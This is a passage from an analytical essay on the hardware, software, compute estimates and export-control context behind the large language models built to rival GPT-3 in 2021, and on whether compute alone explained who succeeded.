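Huawei's training software, MindSpore, did part of this planning. A researcher added a short note to each operation on how to split it, and the software worked out which data the chips had to exchange and when. Although the feature was called "Auto-parallel", engineers had to choose the division themselves. In 2021 a tool that would search for the best division automatically was still among Zeng and colleagues' plans.

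#### Half the chips for part of the run

Partway through, the developers cut the run from 2,048 chips to 1,024 to free the rest for other experiments. They also cut the batch from 2,048 text sequences to 1,024. The chips still in the run had a combined peak of 262 petaflop/s, just above the yardstick, but based on Huawei's test results, they were equivalent to only about 1,100 to 1,350 V100s.

The developers' training text includes web pages that Common Crawl collected up to December 2020, and they published their paper in April 2021. The training run therefore lasted less than five months, unless they added the newest pages after it had begun.

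Although PanGu-α's developers led the laboratory's flagship project, they could not keep half of the machine until the end of training. They stopped while the model was still improving, possibly because they had lost 1,024 chips, though they don't say so.

### What US restrictions meant for the Ascend

Peng Cheng Laboratory describes PanGu-α's hardware and software as "domestic". Huawei designed the chip, the Ascend 910, and wrote the software, but it had no factory that could make the chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, produced it with an advanced process.

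The United States cut off this supply while Chinese developers were working on models to rival GPT-3. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* explains that TSMC needed a licence from the US Department of Commerce to ship any chips to Huawei after 15 September 2020. AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* shows that TSMC announced the halt in advance, and the company told Fortune (2024) that it had not supplied Huawei since.

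PanGu-α's run probably began at least two months after the cut-off, given the date of its training text. It could go ahead despite the restrictions because TSMC had been making Ascend chips since 2019, and those already delivered still worked. Fortune (2020) reported in August that Huawei was also stockpiling chips to prepare for the cut-off, although the article is about phones and mobile networks rather than AI.

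Under the restrictions, Huawei could no longer sell systems with the Ascend 910, according to TechInsights, though customers could still rent the chip through Huawei's cloud service. Huawei also could not have TSMC manufacture an improved design. Because the supply of Ascends was now fixed, a cluster of 4,096 of them was hard to replace or copy.

Other Chinese developers did not face the same barrier in 2021, because the restrictions applied to Huawei and not to China as a whole. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the controls that stopped Nvidia from selling A100s to China to October 2022. Baidu and Inspur could still legally buy Nvidia's best chips when they trained their models.

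The events of 2021 are therefore a weak test of whether cutting off chips stops a rival. The United States had cut off one supplier, Huawei, after it had delivered thousands of chips, and left the market leader free to sell. Huawei later got around the ban by redesigning the Ascend for SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* relays reports that Huawei also used shell companies to get two million more pieces of Ascend silicon from TSMC.

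### ERNIE 3.0 Titan: one model on two kinds of chip

Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan on its own clusters of V100s and on Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Laboratory, almost certainly in Cloud Brain II. Sun and colleagues do not state how many V100s they used or how they divided the training between the two sites. The figure of 2,048 V100s in their paper comes from a calculation about GPT-3, not from their own run. The model was still in training when they published the paper in December 2021, so all their test results come from an unfinished version.

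A separate paper on Baidu's software gives a better idea of what the company could do with its own GPUs. In *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle*, Ao, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran a GPT-style model with 146 billion parameters on 512 V100s. Each chip achieved 60.8 teraflop/s, or 48.7% of its peak.

This makes Baidu's estimate of 28 days to train GPT-3, which assumed half of peak speed, more believable. But the 48.7% may include recomputed operations, in which case the comparable utilisation is about 36%.

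#### Why the same software ran badly on the Ascend

Moving a training run to another manufacturer's chips requires adapting the software, because each kind of chip has its own programs for basic operations, way of sending data to other chips and scheduler. Baidu had to connect PaddlePaddle, its software for building and training neural networks, to Huawei's software, which Huawei was still changing rapidly.

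The chips also had different strengths. The Ascend was fast at arithmetic on 2-byte numbers, but it slowed down when table sizes changed between steps, as often happens with texts of different lengths. Baidu's engineers rewrote these operations to use tables of fixed size. They also programmed the chip with a lower-level method instead of the one that plans the whole calculation in advance.

The small layers in ERNIE 3.0 Titan caused the biggest problem. Most of the model is a network of 48 large layers that serves all tasks. Two networks of 12 small layers each sit on top of it, one for understanding text and one for writing it. By the usual formula, a small layer has about 7 million parameters, while a large one has over 5 billion.

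A chip takes a moment to start each operation, however little arithmetic it involves, and this delay was longer on the Ascend than on a GPU. The small layers therefore took far longer than their size would suggest. One slow stage in a pipeline delays all the others, because the servers before and after it have to wait.

#### The 2.17-fold speed-up

Baidu's solution was to divide the model differently on the Ascends. Ao and colleagues compared the division they used on GPUs with one that took account of the Ascend's weaknesses:

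| Division of the model | Chips for one copy | Chips for four copies | Speed with four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on GPUs | 392 | 1,568 | 1 |
| Adapted to the Ascend | 480 | 1,920 | 2.17 |

The new layout used 22% more chips, which accounts for some of the gain. The speed-up per chip was about 1.77 times (2.17 / 1.22). Better balance alone helped Baidu as much as adding three-quarters more Ascend chips would have under the old layout.

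The engineers may have spread the model's small layers over more servers. With eight chips per server, a copy of the model grew from 49 servers to 60. The original 49 could have been one server for each of the 48 large layers and one for all the small layers. Using 12 servers for the small layers instead would make 60. This is only an inference from the numbers of chips, but it would explain how so few extra chips could remove such a large delay.

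Once the layout was balanced, it worked well at larger scale. Baidu went from one copy of the model on 480 chips to four copies on 1,920, with four times as much text per batch, and kept 91.7% of the speed per chip, so the whole system ran about 3.7 times as fast.

Baidu's experience suggests that following OpenAI took engineering skill as well as access to compute. Baidu could use Peng Cheng Laboratory's chips, but its existing software layout got little more than half of their potential performance. To get the rest, the company needed engineers who understood the model, the chips and the network well.

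Sun and colleagues mention GPU memory errors and faulty connections that suddenly slowed communication. PaddlePaddle could automatically replace a broken machine and resume from a saved copy of the run. In a month of tests on Baidu's production systems, this meant about a third fewer long training jobs failed and had to start again.

Memory also influenced the shape of ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Baidu's engineers wanted a wider network, but the table that turns the model's output into words would then have been hard to fit in one server with eight 32-gigabyte chips, so they widened the middle of each layer instead. The middle is usually four times as wide as the rest of the network, as in PanGu-α, but in ERNIE 3.0 Titan it is 16 times as wide.

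### Yuan 1.0: a model designed around its cluster

Inspur makes servers, including the GPU servers that other companies train models on. It trained Yuan 1.0 on 2,128 GPUs and reports that they ran at a steady 45% of their theoretical peak speed. Wu and colleagues don't say what type of GPU they used or who owned the cluster. Given its business, Inspur probably built the cluster itself.

The paper doesn't give the length of the run, but at 45% of peak, the operations that Wu and colleagues count would take about 34 days on V100s or 14 days on A100s. Their count includes recomputed operations. If their utilisation figure does too, utilisation without recomputation is 34%, slightly above the comparable figures for Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG.

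AI21 and Baidu adjusted their models to suit their hardware, but Inspur made this the central idea of its paper. Wu and colleagues worked out how the model's dimensions affect the balance between calculation and communication, and chose dimensions that would keep the GPUs busy.

#### Wide rather than deep

Their argument for a wide model starts with tensor parallelism. If engineers double the width of a layer, they quadruple the arithmetic in its main multiplications, because both sides of each table become twice as long. The results that the GPUs have to exchange only double. In a wider model, each GPU therefore spends more of its time calculating and less of it waiting for data. Wu and colleagues express this as

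calculation time / communication time ∝ t/(t − 1) × (width + sequence length/6)

where t is the number of GPUs that share a layer. Yuan 1.0 is 16,384 numbers wide and GPT-3 is 12,288. Both read sequences of 2,048 tokens. With eight GPUs per layer, the ratio is about 32% better for Yuan's width than for GPT-3's.

A wider model also needs fewer layers to reach a given size. Yuan 1.0 reaches 245 billion parameters with 76 layers, the same number of layers as Jurassic-1, while a model of GPT-3's width would need about 135. The extra layers would either add work to each pipeline stage or require a longer pipeline with more idle time.

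Wu and colleagues still had to choose the batch size. They wanted a large batch to keep the pipeline full, but one below 10 million tokens, because training can become unstable beyond that. They settled on 3,360 sequences, or 6.9 million tokens. Each of the seven copies of the model received 480 sequences per batch and fed them through its 38 stages one at a time. By the formula for pipelines, the idle time was 37/480, or 7.7% of the working time.

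The 76 layers divide evenly into 38 stages of two, and the 3,360 sequences among the seven copies. A team with a different cluster would have had good reason to build a model of a different shape.

#### Trial runs on the same machine

Inspur also used the cluster to decide what kind of model to build. It trained two 13-billion-parameter models on 1,792 GPUs and 300 billion tokens. One processed text strictly from left to right, like GPT-3, and the other could process the whole opening passage at once. The left-to-right model did better on tasks without further training, while the other did better after fine-tuning. Inspur chose the left-to-right design because fine-tuning a 245-billion-parameter model would have cost too much.

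The two trial models together used about 17% as much compute as the main run, similar to the 14% that OpenAI used on its smaller versions of GPT-3. A developer with enough compute for only one large run would have had to make this choice without the trials.

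## How closely did training compute track results?

A model's training compute depends on the cluster's peak speed, how long the run lasted and how busy the chips were. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens estimates it without those figures and puts the models on one scale, but several developers did not clearly publish their number of training tokens. The table gives compute in units of 10^23 FLOP.

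| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the rule | Developer's own figure | Quality against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 | 3.14 | – |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | about 40 billion (disputed) | 0.5 | none | no test scores at this size |
| HyperCLOVA | 204 billion | 150 to 300 billion (inferred) | 1.8 to 3.7 | none | no test scores at this size |
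| LaMDA | 137 billion | 320 to 430 billion (inferred) | 2.7 to 3.5 | 3.55 | worse on average without examples |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 | none | about equal |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 | none | better |
| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2.65 | 3.54 | Chinese tests only |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 | 6.3 | better on most tasks |
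| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | unknown | unknown | none | Chinese tests only, on an unfinished model |

The rivals differ by less than 4 to 1 in parameters but by about 17 to 1 in compute.

Google calculated its compute figure for LaMDA from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Dividing that figure by 6 × 137 billion parameters gives about 430 billion tokens, or 320 billion if the figure includes recomputed operations. DeepMind's figure for Gopher is higher than 6 × parameters × tokens because it counts more kinds of operation.

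Most of the evidence on the models' quality came from their developers. DeepMind, for example, reported that Gopher beat the best earlier language models, including GPT-3, on 100 tasks, or 81% of those it compared.

### Yuan 1.0: six or eight operations?

Wu and colleagues list Yuan 1.0 at 4,095 petaflop/s-days beside GPT-3 at 3,640, as if Inspur had used an eighth more compute than OpenAI. But Inspur's figure uses the factor of 8, which includes recomputed operations, and OpenAI's does not. With a factor of 6, Yuan's compute is

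6 × 245.73 billion × 180 billion = 2.65 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,070 petaflop/s-days

This is 16% less than GPT-3's.

Inspur still had plenty of unused text when it stopped training. Wu and colleagues describe its 5-terabyte corpus as enough to train the model without repeating any text. According to Peng Cheng Laboratory, PanGu-α's 1.1-terabyte corpus contained about 250 billion tokens. At the same ratio, Inspur's corpus would have contained more than a trillion tokens, and the training run used about a sixth of that.

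### PanGu-α: 40 billion tokens or 400 billion?

PanGu-α is larger than GPT-3, but estimates of how much text it processed differ by a factor of ten.

Outsiders usually report that Huawei's model was trained on about 40 billion tokens, as VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* did in the week the paper came out. Wu and colleagues at Inspur put its training compute at 796.3 petaflop/s-days, which implies about 43 billion tokens at the 8 FLOP per parameter per token they used. Published compute estimates range from 5 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, mainly because some use 6 FLOP instead of 8.

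These sources are probably not independent. Zeng and colleagues published a graph of the model's error against tokens processed, and analysts have taken the figure of 40 billion tokens from the point where the largest model's line ends.

The same paper's list of training settings seems to contradict the curve. It has 130,000 training steps beside the number 2,048, and another 130,000 beside 1,024. If these numbers are batch sizes, counted in sequences of 1,024 tokens, the total is

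(130,000 × 2,048 + 130,000 × 1,024) × 1,024 = 409 billion tokens

That would make 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, well above GPT-3's total. The hardware was fast enough for this. At 30% of peak speed, roughly what DeepMind and Nvidia achieved, the run would have taken 50 days, and the developers had up to five months.

But the developers also used 2,048 chips in the first phase and 1,024 in the second, and the list probably shows those numbers. Zeng and colleagues explain that they plotted the curve against tokens because the largest model's batch size was not comparable with those of the two smaller versions. Yet the list also gives 1,024 for the 13-billion-parameter version, so if these were batch sizes, that version and the largest model would have had the same batch size for half the run. Huawei Ascend, the company's website for users of its AI chips, later compared the training settings of several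 large models. It gives a batch size for GPT-3 but leaves PanGu-α's blank, which would be odd if the original paper had stated it. If the list does show chips, the common reading that the developers halved the batch size when they halved the number of chips would also be a mistake.

Zeng and colleagues' breakdown of the training text doesn't settle the matter because its figures are inconsistent. Multiplying the size of each source by the number of times the model went through it gives a total of 318 billion tokens. But they also state each source's share of the training mix, and the e-books' share implies a total of 104 billion tokens, while the public datasets' share implies 920 billion.

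The lower figure also fits Kim and colleagues' description of the largest PanGu-α's training as ongoing work. On balance, 40 billion tokens is the better-supported number, but it implies an awkwardly small batch. Spread over 260,000 steps, it comes to about 150 sequences per step, roughly one-twentieth of GPT-3's batch size. Each of the 16 copies of the model would have had nine or ten sequences per step to send through 16 pipeline stages. If they went in one at a time, the chips would have been idle more than half the time.

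If the figure of 40 billion tokens is right, PanGu-α's developers trained their model with a sixth of GPT-3's compute, even though their machine met the Baidu yardstick. At 30% of peak speed, 2,048 Ascend chips could do that much training in less than four days. Something other than peak speed must have limited the training, perhaps idle chips, breakdowns or competition for the machine. Zeng and colleagues call the model "under-trained".

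### HyperCLOVA: estimates ten times apart

Naver did not publish the number of training tokens for its largest model either. The Akronomicon, an online database of large models, lists the model's training compute as 630 petaflop/s-days, or 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, without a source. Another estimate is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The low estimate, 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, implies that Naver trained its flagship on only 44 billion tokens and used less compute on it than on the 82-billion-parameter version. Kim and colleagues trained the smaller model on 150 billion tokens for their experiments, which took 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and on 300 billion tokens for the version in Naver's HyperCLOVA Studio tool. At the speed Naver achieved on the smaller model, the low estimate would also mean that training the flagship took ten days, rather than the months that Naver's Nako Sung mentioned.

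The high estimate rests partly on the launch announcement, in which Naver said it had tokenised 560 billion pieces of Korean data to develop HyperCLOVA. If the model had trained on all of them once, the rule would give 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which the estimate rounds down. But 560 billion is the size of the corpus, from which Kim and colleagues drew training text at random. The longest run they describe used 300 billion tokens. VentureBeat confuses the same two quantities for GPT-3. It reports 499 billion training tokens, which is the size of OpenAI's dataset, but the run used 300 billion.

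If Naver trained its largest model for as long as the smaller ones, it used between 1.8 and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The upper end is more likely because it fits the length of the run better. HyperCLOVA would then have used roughly as much compute as GPT-3, though this is inferred from the smaller models.

### Why training losses don't settle which model is better

Wu and colleagues treat training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, as a common scale for results. They report a loss of 1.64 for Yuan 1.0, 1.73 for GPT-3 and 2.49 for PanGu-α, and point out that Yuan's is the smallest.

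The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A model with a loss of 1.73 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among e^1.73, or 5.6, equally likely tokens, while for PanGu-α the number is 12.

Average losses per token aren't directly comparable between models, because each model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, cuts text differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one tokeniser cuts the page into 500 tokens and the other into 700, the average losses are 2.40 and 1.71, which makes the second model look much better even though both predict the page equally well.

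Korean shows how large this effect can be. GPT-3's tokeniser works with bytes, the units in which computers store text, and Kim and colleagues explain that it splits a single Korean character into three bytes. A model that has seen the first two can often guess the third, so it gets a low loss on that token while knowing very little about Korean.

Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, if they test both models on the same text. This doesn't work across languages, because one Chinese character carries more information than one Latin letter. It also doesn't help when each developer measures the loss on its own training text, because repetitive text is easier to predict.

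Even comparisons within one family of models can mislead. Zeng and colleagues tested all three sizes of PanGu-α on text they had set aside. Perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) fell from 19.3 for the smallest model to 17.7 for the middle one and 15.6 for the largest. But the test text came from Common Crawl, which made up 63% of the largest model's training mix and only 10% of the other two's. Some of the largest model's lead probably comes from training on a larger share of that kind of text.

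### What the test scores show

Test questions with right answers are a better basis for comparison, but few tests cover more than one of the non-English models. GPT-3 is a weak baseline in Korean, which made up less than 0.02% of its training text by character count, so HyperCLOVA could beat it in Korean without being a better model overall.

The Chinese comparisons are weaker than they look because Inspur measured its model, Yuan 1.0, against two models about a twentieth of its size. On WebQA, a set of questions that the models answered from memory, Wu and colleagues report average scores of 40.5 for Yuan 1.0, 30.7 for ERNIE 3.0 and 9.8 for PanGu-α. ERNIE 3.0 is Baidu's earlier model with 10 billion parameters, not ERNIE 3.0 Titan. The PanGu-α scores match those that Zeng and colleagues published for the 13-billion-parameter version.

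No such scores exist for the largest PanGu-α. Peng Cheng Laboratory says that testing it was slow and laborious, and lists 64 Ascend chips for running it, compared with 8 for the smaller versions. Evaluating the model therefore also took a fair amount of hardware. Zeng and colleagues offer only their impression that people would accept about 90% of its poems, summaries, dialogues and stories.

The clearest evidence of how results depend on compute comes from Naver's smaller models. Kim and colleagues trained models of eight sizes on the same corpus with the same tokeniser and compared them after each had trained on 150 billion tokens, so compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters. The table shows four of the eight.

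| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Reading questions, exact answers | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 million | 1.2 × 10^20 | 8.9 | 29.0 | 73.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 83.9 |
| 13 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 87.9 |
| 82 billion | 7.4 × 10^22 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 88.2 |

More compute gave better results in every column, but the gains shrank quickly. On Naver's six tasks, the last step up in model size used 6.3 times as much compute and added between 0.3 and 5 points. If the largest models behave similarly, Yuan's 16% compute shortfall against GPT-3 would be too small to detect in test scores, and PanGu-α's sixfold shortfall might lower its scores by only a few points. The guess about PanGu-α is less certain because it used less compute by training on less text, while Naver's smaller models used less because they had fewer parameters.

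Differences in training text can matter as much as a moderate difference in compute. Zeng and colleagues compared their smallest PanGu-α model with CPM, an earlier Chinese model that also has 2.6 billion parameters. PanGu-α scored 5 points higher on reading comprehension and on answering questions from memory, and 7 points higher on filling in missing words. The researchers mainly credit their larger and more varied collection of text. A PanGu-α model five times bigger scored another 4 points higher on the first two kinds of task and 2 points higher on the third.

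LaMDA's results suggest the same at full size. It had about as much training compute as GPT-3, but its base model did worse on average when neither was given examples of the task. Google ran these tests while developing FLAN, a version of LaMDA tuned to follow instructions. It had trained LaMDA on a lot of dialogue, which may have prepared the model poorly for such tests.

### When compute is part of the definition

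In a study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier found that only fairly rich companies developed "GPT-3-like" models in the two years after GPT-3, sometimes with universities or state bodies as partners. He is 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory did so alone.

In the study's short summary, "GPT-3-like" means similar to GPT-3 in design and purpose, with similar or better capabilities. The formal definition instead covers any dense model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP to predict text one token at a time, regardless of its capabilities.

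The finding is partly true by definition, because a model had to use at least 10^23 FLOP to count as GPT-3-like. At the speed OpenAI got from its V100s, that takes about 47,000 GPU-days, so any developer of such a model must have had access to a great deal of compute. If a small group had matched GPT-3 with a tenth of the compute, the definition would have excluded its model, even though that result would have been strong evidence that compute was not the main barrier.

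Whether a 2021 model meets the threshold also has little to do with how good it was. LaMDA meets it even though it did worse than GPT-3. PanGu-α falls short, and nobody has published test scores for it. HyperCLOVA meets the threshold under only one of the two estimates.

The finding is partly circular because the definition requires a lot of compute. But the definition doesn't specify who provides it, so a university with a large enough grant of computer time could have qualified. No university did so alone, which is evidence about who had access to that much compute.

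Fewer models count as rivals if we judge them by quality instead of the threshold. In published English-language results, only Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG and Jurassic-1 match or beat GPT-3. Each used at least as much training compute as GPT-3. This is what we would expect if compute explains the results, but there are only three cases, and all three teams also had skilled engineers.

Stronger support comes from the fact that no developer is known to have matched GPT-3's quality in 2021 with much less compute. EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to replicate GPT-3, trained a model with about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just under Cottier's threshold. That model, released in February 2022, was worse than GPT-3. A month later, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla implied that a smaller model trained on more text could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of its compute. But with the methods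 developers used in 2021, matching GPT-3 seems to have taken roughly as much compute as OpenAI had used, and LaMDA shows that this amount did not guarantee success.

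## Was compute enough on its own, and could anyone do without it?

Every developer on the 2021 list had a large cluster, but their successes alone don't show that the clusters were why they succeeded. The developers that came late or fell short are a better test. Compute was not enough if other organisations had similar machines and built nothing like GPT-3, and a large cluster was not necessary if skilled teams managed without one.

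### Google had the chips and came late

Google did not clearly surpass GPT-3 until PaLM, a dense 540-billion-parameter model published in April 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier puts Google's delay at about 18 months, presumably because Google finished training PaLM well before publishing it.

A shortage of chips is a poor explanation. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Google presented Meena, a chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters. The research group Epoch estimates that training it took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total and roughly ten times what the trend for language models predicted at that date. Such estimates can be off by a factor of two, but even half that amount would have been far above the trend.

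Cottier asked people who had worked in the field why Google didn't build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, said that labs like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but that "it's unclear to me whether it would have been a priority". Turc found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not especially surprising. Turc doesn't claim to know what Google's managers were thinking.

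Google co-founder Sergey Brin has since said much the same. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes his remarks at Stanford in December 2025 about the years after Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its rivals. He said that Google had underinvested, "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute", and was afraid to release chatbots because they say dumb things. Brin was speaking with hindsight, but founders rarely make up mistakes like these. On this account, Google's language researchers were short of compute because Google had decided to use it elsewhere.

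DeepMind also trained on Google's chips, and it had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI's paper, about 11 months sooner than Google did by Cottier's dates. Access to hardware can hardly explain the gap between DeepMind and Google.

DeepMind had started earlier. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards, to use in research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". His move may also have mattered, since he would have known how seriously OpenAI took scale.

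Cottier concludes that the bottleneck for both DeepMind and Google was recognizing how useful a much larger language model would be. Cottier ranks OpenAI first in attention to scaling, followed by DeepMind and then Google, but allows that DeepMind's researchers may have understood the benefits as well as OpenAI's did and been less willing to bet on them. A published result can supply missing understanding fairly quickly, but it may not persuade a cautious company to spend the money.

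Some observers expected this caution to last. In the essay *scaling hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 came out, the pseudonymous writer Gwern judged it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research. This prediction proved wrong about DeepMind within months but was more accurate about Google.

### How far ahead of schedule was GPT-3?

If rivals could have built such a model earlier and didn't, GPT-3 should have appeared sooner than past spending would suggest. Cottier estimates that it came 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three estimates of when people would have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute:

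| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trends in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| Upper range of the trend for language models | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| Opinion of one researcher | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months.

For the first estimate, Cottier extended five trend lines fitted to Epoch's data on earlier models. Cottier gave the most weight to the line for language models, whose training compute had been growing about sixfold a year. That line reaches GPT-3's level in October 2021.

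But the trend is an average, and GPT-3 used an unusually large amount of compute. Language models that used ten times as much compute as the trend were fairly common, so for his second estimate Cottier looked for the date when the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That was July 2020, only two months after OpenAI's paper. The third estimate comes from a researcher who had trained large language models and thought GPT-3 had led other labs to move in this direction about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

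The result is less certain than the interval suggests. The three estimates run from 2 to 25 months, and Cottier concedes that the interval should be wider because the first two use the same data. One of the five trend lines doesn't reach GPT-3's level until October 2026. Without that line, the first estimate drops to about 19 months and the overall figure to about 9. The most heavily weighted method implies that GPT-3 arrived close to when a very expensive model would have been expected to.

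Still, all three estimates have the same sign, and Cottier's explanation is plausible. OpenAI was willing and able to spend more on a single model than its competitors, and the willingness probably mattered more. The trend lines show what developers chose to spend, and a company like Google could have spent much more.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Like Google, Microsoft had machines to spare. It had built the cluster that OpenAI very likely used for GPT-3, and it had its own training software, DeepSpeed. Its Turing-NLG was the largest dense language model before GPT-3. Yet Microsoft did not announce a model larger than GPT-3 until October 2021, and it trained that model on Nvidia's supercomputer. OpenAI had exclusive use of the cluster in Azure, but Microsoft could have built another. Cottier doubts that Microsoft and Nvidia would have trained such a large model if GPT-3 had been a disappointment.

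Amazon rented AI21 Labs the GPUs for Jurassic-1 but had no model of its own on the 2021 list.

In May 2022, Meta published OPT-175B, an attempt to copy GPT-3. The developers of 2021 had each tried to improve on GPT-3 or adapt it, for example with more parameters or in another language. Meta trained a series of models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, released the code and a logbook of its hardware problems, and offered the largest model's weights to researchers who applied for them.

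Most of Meta's two-year delay came before the project began, according to Cottier's reconstruction of the timing. A core team of 11 took 78 days to produce a trained model, including 33 days of training. The paper followed four months later, in May 2022, so Meta must have started in about October 2021, some 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier puts the computing cost of the whole project at $6 million, including $1.7 million for the final training run.

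The reason for Meta's late start is uncertain, because nobody from the company has given an account like Turc's or Irving's. The obvious guess is that Meta gave the work a low priority. Waiting also let Meta use A100s and a more mature version of Nvidia's free Megatron software.

#### Did Meta succeed?

Meta reported that OPT-175B was comparable to GPT-3, and Cottier's study lists it as the first successful replication. After a reader questioned this, Cottier wrote, "I probably would not have classed OPT-175B as a successful replication" if starting over with a reconsidered definition of success.

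Cottier looked into the argument that Meta was comparing OPT with a GPT-3 that OpenAI had kept improving after 2020, and doesn't think it does much to defend OPT. For the standard tests, Meta seems to have used OpenAI's published 2020 scores wherever it could, and to have tested the current GPT-3 through OpenAI's API mainly as a check or a substitute.

The comparison between Meta's OPT models and GPT-3 was rough. On one reading test, Meta could not reproduce GPT-3's published results through the API. On a yes-or-no test about word meanings, all the OPT models beat GPT-3, but OpenAI's published scores for that test looked questionable to Meta's researchers.

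If OPT-175B did fall short, that strengthens the case that compute was not enough on its own. Meta had the chips, OpenAI's published description, free software and experienced engineers, and it was trying to do exactly what OpenAI had done.

PanGu-α may be a similar case, since its developers had thousands of chips and stopped training while the model was still improving. Cottier considers three explanations about equally likely: they ran out of time, ran out of money for computing, or couldn't fix a technical problem before a deadline. Only the second is clearly a shortage of compute.

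### Who else could have paid?

The compute for a GPT-3-like model cost between $1 million and $10 million. Cottier guesses that at least thousands of companies, and most states, had that much money. They could have rented the machines, as AI21 did. But by September 2022 Cottier could find only 13 such models, including GPT-3, and several came from the same few companies.

Even if the guess is ten times too high, only a small fraction of those who could have bought the compute did. Most of the rest presumably never considered it. A supermarket chain with $10 million to spare, for example, had no team to train a language model and no use for one. The comparison is therefore weaker than the one with Google, but it still shows that having the money explains little by itself.

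Sber, a large, majority state-owned Russian bank, is closer to a real test. Its researchers set out to reproduce GPT-3's design. Their model had 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3. It is unclear whether Sber could have trained a larger model, but it probably didn't stop there for lack of money.

### EleutherAI: ready for 175 billion parameters, stopped at 20 billion

Unlike Google, the volunteers of EleutherAI believed in large language models from the beginning but had no machines of their own. The group's light-hearted history of itself, *year one* (2021), describes how the volunteers came together on Discord, a chat platform, in the summer of 2020 to see how far they could get towards a GPT-3 that anyone could use.

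EleutherAI's first computing power came from Google. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had tried to copy GPT-2 and still had free use of TPUs through a Google programme for researchers. Google seems to have run the programme to test and advertise the chips. The volunteers had enough TPU time for small models, but not for one of GPT-3's size.

They also struggled with the software, so more chips alone would not have solved their problems at this stage. To use the TPUs, they needed a little-known library called Mesh TensorFlow, and their history is full of complaints about it. They trained models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, which they regarded as practice and left on their hard drives for months before releasing them in March 2021.

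In January 2021 EleutherAI announced a deal with CoreWeave, an American cloud company, which promised the GPUs to train a model of GPT-3's size. No money changed hands. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the weights. CoreWeave wanted to rent GPUs to people training large models but had no machine learning engineers who knew what those customers needed. EleutherAI's volunteers would test the hardware to find out, and CoreWeave would then buy more of it.

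EleutherAI reported that by the summer it had code that could handle 175 billion parameters or more, but a worldwide GPU shortage had delayed its hardware. Meanwhile, some members used the spare TPUs to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. This is good evidence that the group could match OpenAI at a size it had the computing power to train, but weaker evidence that it could have done so with a model almost 30 times larger, which is much harder to keep running.

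The group never produced the full-size model, but in February 2022 it released one with 20 billion parameters. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the largest dense model of its type with public weights at the time. According to InfoQ (2022), the group couldn't afford the trial runs needed to find good training settings, so it took them from the GPT-3 paper. Because OpenAI had published those settings, the group needed somewhat less compute.

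The A100s that CoreWeave supplied ran at 117 teraflop/s each, which was 37.5% of their peak and a better utilisation than OpenAI had got from its V100s. At that speed, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations would have taken about 31,000 GPU-days, or a month on a thousand A100s. Naver had a machine of that size. EleutherAI used less than a third as much compute for its 20-billion-parameter model as GPT-3 had needed.

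#### Was it really the compute?

Sid Black, who did the most work on the model, told Cottier that compute had become the group's bottleneck and that they could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. After reading Cottier's more sceptical draft, Black estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the necessary talent and lacked only the compute. Cottier's own estimates are not quite consistent. In one passage of the study, Cottier calls Black's estimate overconfident and puts the chance of success with enough compute at more than 20%, but in another puts it at 65%.

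A participant has since disputed the premise, saying that EleutherAI could have trained a full-size model and chose not to. If so, the group's priorities decided the outcome, as Google's did. EleutherAI's own account of its history gives this some support, since the group describes building an open GPT-3 as a first step towards research on large models and never its final goal.

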